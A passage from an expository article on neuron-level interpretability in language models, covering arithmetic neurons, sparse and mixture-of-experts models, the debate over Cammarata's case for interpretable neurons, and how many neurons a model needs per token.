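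The neurons fall into sets whose responses to numbers repeat with different periods. A neuron with a period of 10 responds in the same way to 4, 14 and 24, so it indicates the last digit. One with a period of 2 distinguishes odd numbers from even ones. No single neuron of this kind gives the answer, but several with different periods can narrow it down.

Feucht and colleagues first learned which directions in activation space affect the answers, then picked the neurons whose output weights lie closely along those directions. Shilov and colleagues tested how well their own attribution scores would find the same neurons. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer included 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had identified for weekdays, but only 17 of the 28 for plain addition. Shilov and colleagues' own example of an addition group has just eight neurons, in layers 18 and 19. The two methods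 place addition in roughly the same part of the model but don't pick out exactly the same neurons.

### Models with sparse connections or experts

Researchers can also build models in which small circuits should be easier to find. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything the model did not need for each of several simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

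One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit used two MLP neurons, one that detected quotation marks of either kind and one that distinguished single from double. Attention then copied the type of the opening mark to the end of the text. This is close to a complete explanation, but sparser models of a given size were less capable. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to make the models much larger while keeping them interpretable. Their work shows that training can produce circuits a person can follow, but not how often ordinary training does so.

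Many recent models are also sparse because they use a mixture of experts, in which each MLP layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Neurons in the experts often look unusually selective. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026), a reply to the work at the AI company Goodfire, tested whether the experts themselves cause this selectivity. If a router sends an expert only computer code, for example, its neurons can fire only for code, even if they would also respond to other text. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in these models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. The reply did not yet include this check on the model that Goodfire studied.

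### The argument for returning to neurons

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made the most ambitious case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay presented as a working hypothesis. He argued that the field had abandoned neurons because it misread its early evidence, some of which he had helped to produce. One circuit in the image network InceptionV1 seemed to show a car feature spreading over several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron that responds to both cats and cars does so because of a V shape they share.

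Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design, because newer design improvements made 99–100% of them easy to interpret without changing the network's size or training data. When Cammarata trained smaller versions, their neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car instead of one. If networks combined unrelated things in one neuron whenever they ran out of neurons, the smaller versions should have had more of these mixed neurons.

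Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its response to related things. One neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it had unrelated meanings.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity.) Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on what counts as one job. A chain of associations can link almost any two things. For example, we could describe a concept cell for two actresses as a cell for blonde actresses in *Friends*. Watching a neuron during training gives better evidence, because it can show that one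 response grew out of another.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They judged what a neuron does by tracing which parts of the model activate it and which parts use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This is an easy test, since even a description that is much too broad can exclude most random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Unlike the earlier scores for descriptions, this test measures how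 much the missing details affect the model. However, it covers only strong activations, which are easier to describe.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active both for a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron made the word "John" more likely in both cases, though the prompts seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

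This makes the neuron's effect easy to describe, but we would need other neurons to tell which John the model is referring to. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented things related to the fact, so a distributed memory could still be interpreted one neuron at a time.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Those classifiers can combine many neurons, so a learned direction still seems to have the advantage for detection.

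Individual neurons may be the right unit in some parts of a model even if other parts use superposition. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a model near full capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. On this account, superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and it is needed much more in the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons add their results to a stream of only 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons for each number, so their contributions can't all be perpendicular. Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons would explain why a circuit needs so many more units when we count the MLP's outputs instead of its neurons.

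### How many neurons are "few"?

Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the experts chosen for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This seems to confirm that models use few neurons at a time, though 7.8% understates the share kept, because they did not remove neurons from a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together would reduce the share to 12%.

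The reply then measured how many neurons 23 models need per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number:

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
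| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The Granite model with 8 billion parameters needs about 170,000 neurons per token to preserve its loss, roughly 850 times the 200 that were nearly enough for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. A circuit for agreement only has to keep one verb's score ahead of another's, but preserving the loss requires good probabilities for every possible next token in ordinary text, which involves grammar, facts, style and much else. Arora and colleagues also chose neurons by their estimated effect and fixed the rest at their means, while the later tests kept the most active neurons and set the rest to zero.

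So a person could understand one narrow behaviour from a list of a few hundred neurons, but not everything a model does with one word. Critics of Cammarata's essay made a similar point about its scale. In the news report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture. Cammarata acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

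Researchers may also be studying only the behaviours they already know about. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original aim of interpretability research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone sees it, including in situations unlike the training data. Results averaged over ordinary text are of little use for this, because a neuron's rare second role may barely affect the average loss and still be the role that matters for safety.

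Even a small circuit that passes its tests may not be a real component of the model. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many methods, including some that intervene on a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods of the time found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Faithfulness could in principle mislead in the same way, because it measures how well a few neurons reproduce a model's output, whether or not that output is any good. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. The random baseline for the neuron groups partly does this, and it makes the 10.3% less impressive.

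In the table for "an", the neurons in layers 14 and 5 reproduce the normal prediction about as well as all six neurons do, and the pair in layers 5 and 12 does nearly as well. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit could report either pair, and either report would be accurate but incomplete. When neurons are redundant, it is safer to describe the whole group and the combinations that work than to present one small circuit as the mechanism.

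### Do small groups favour neurons or populations?

Supporters of single neurons can say that the six "an" neurons are copies, since a localist code may have many copies of each neuron. In Lettvin's story, the surgeon had to remove thousands of cells before Portnoy forgot his mother. Supporters of populations can answer that no single neuron in the group is necessary, as in Hebb's cell assemblies, and that the neurons contribute unequally.

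As with Hebb's assemblies, redundancy alone can't settle which view is right, because they differ on whether each neuron also has other jobs. The "an" group as a whole is very specific, which favours the idea of copies, but its members could still belong to other groups. The clustering program would tend to hide such overlap because it assigned each neuron to only one group at each level of detail. A better test would be to remove or change each of the six neurons while the model processes a wide range of texts without "an", and see whether its performance suffers.

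Addition is closer to a population code, because neurons with different periods provide different parts of the answer. But researchers can list and describe the 28 neurons in this population, so an explanation can use individual neurons as its parts while attributing addition to the group.

A third possibility is that some groups of neurons work through a shared direction. Shilov and colleagues expect certain groups to reinforce one or two such directions in the residual stream, layer after layer. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers could add to the same signal. If the six "an" neurons work this way, removing their shared direction from the stream should do about as much damage as removing all six neurons, and restoring only that direction should repair most of the damage.
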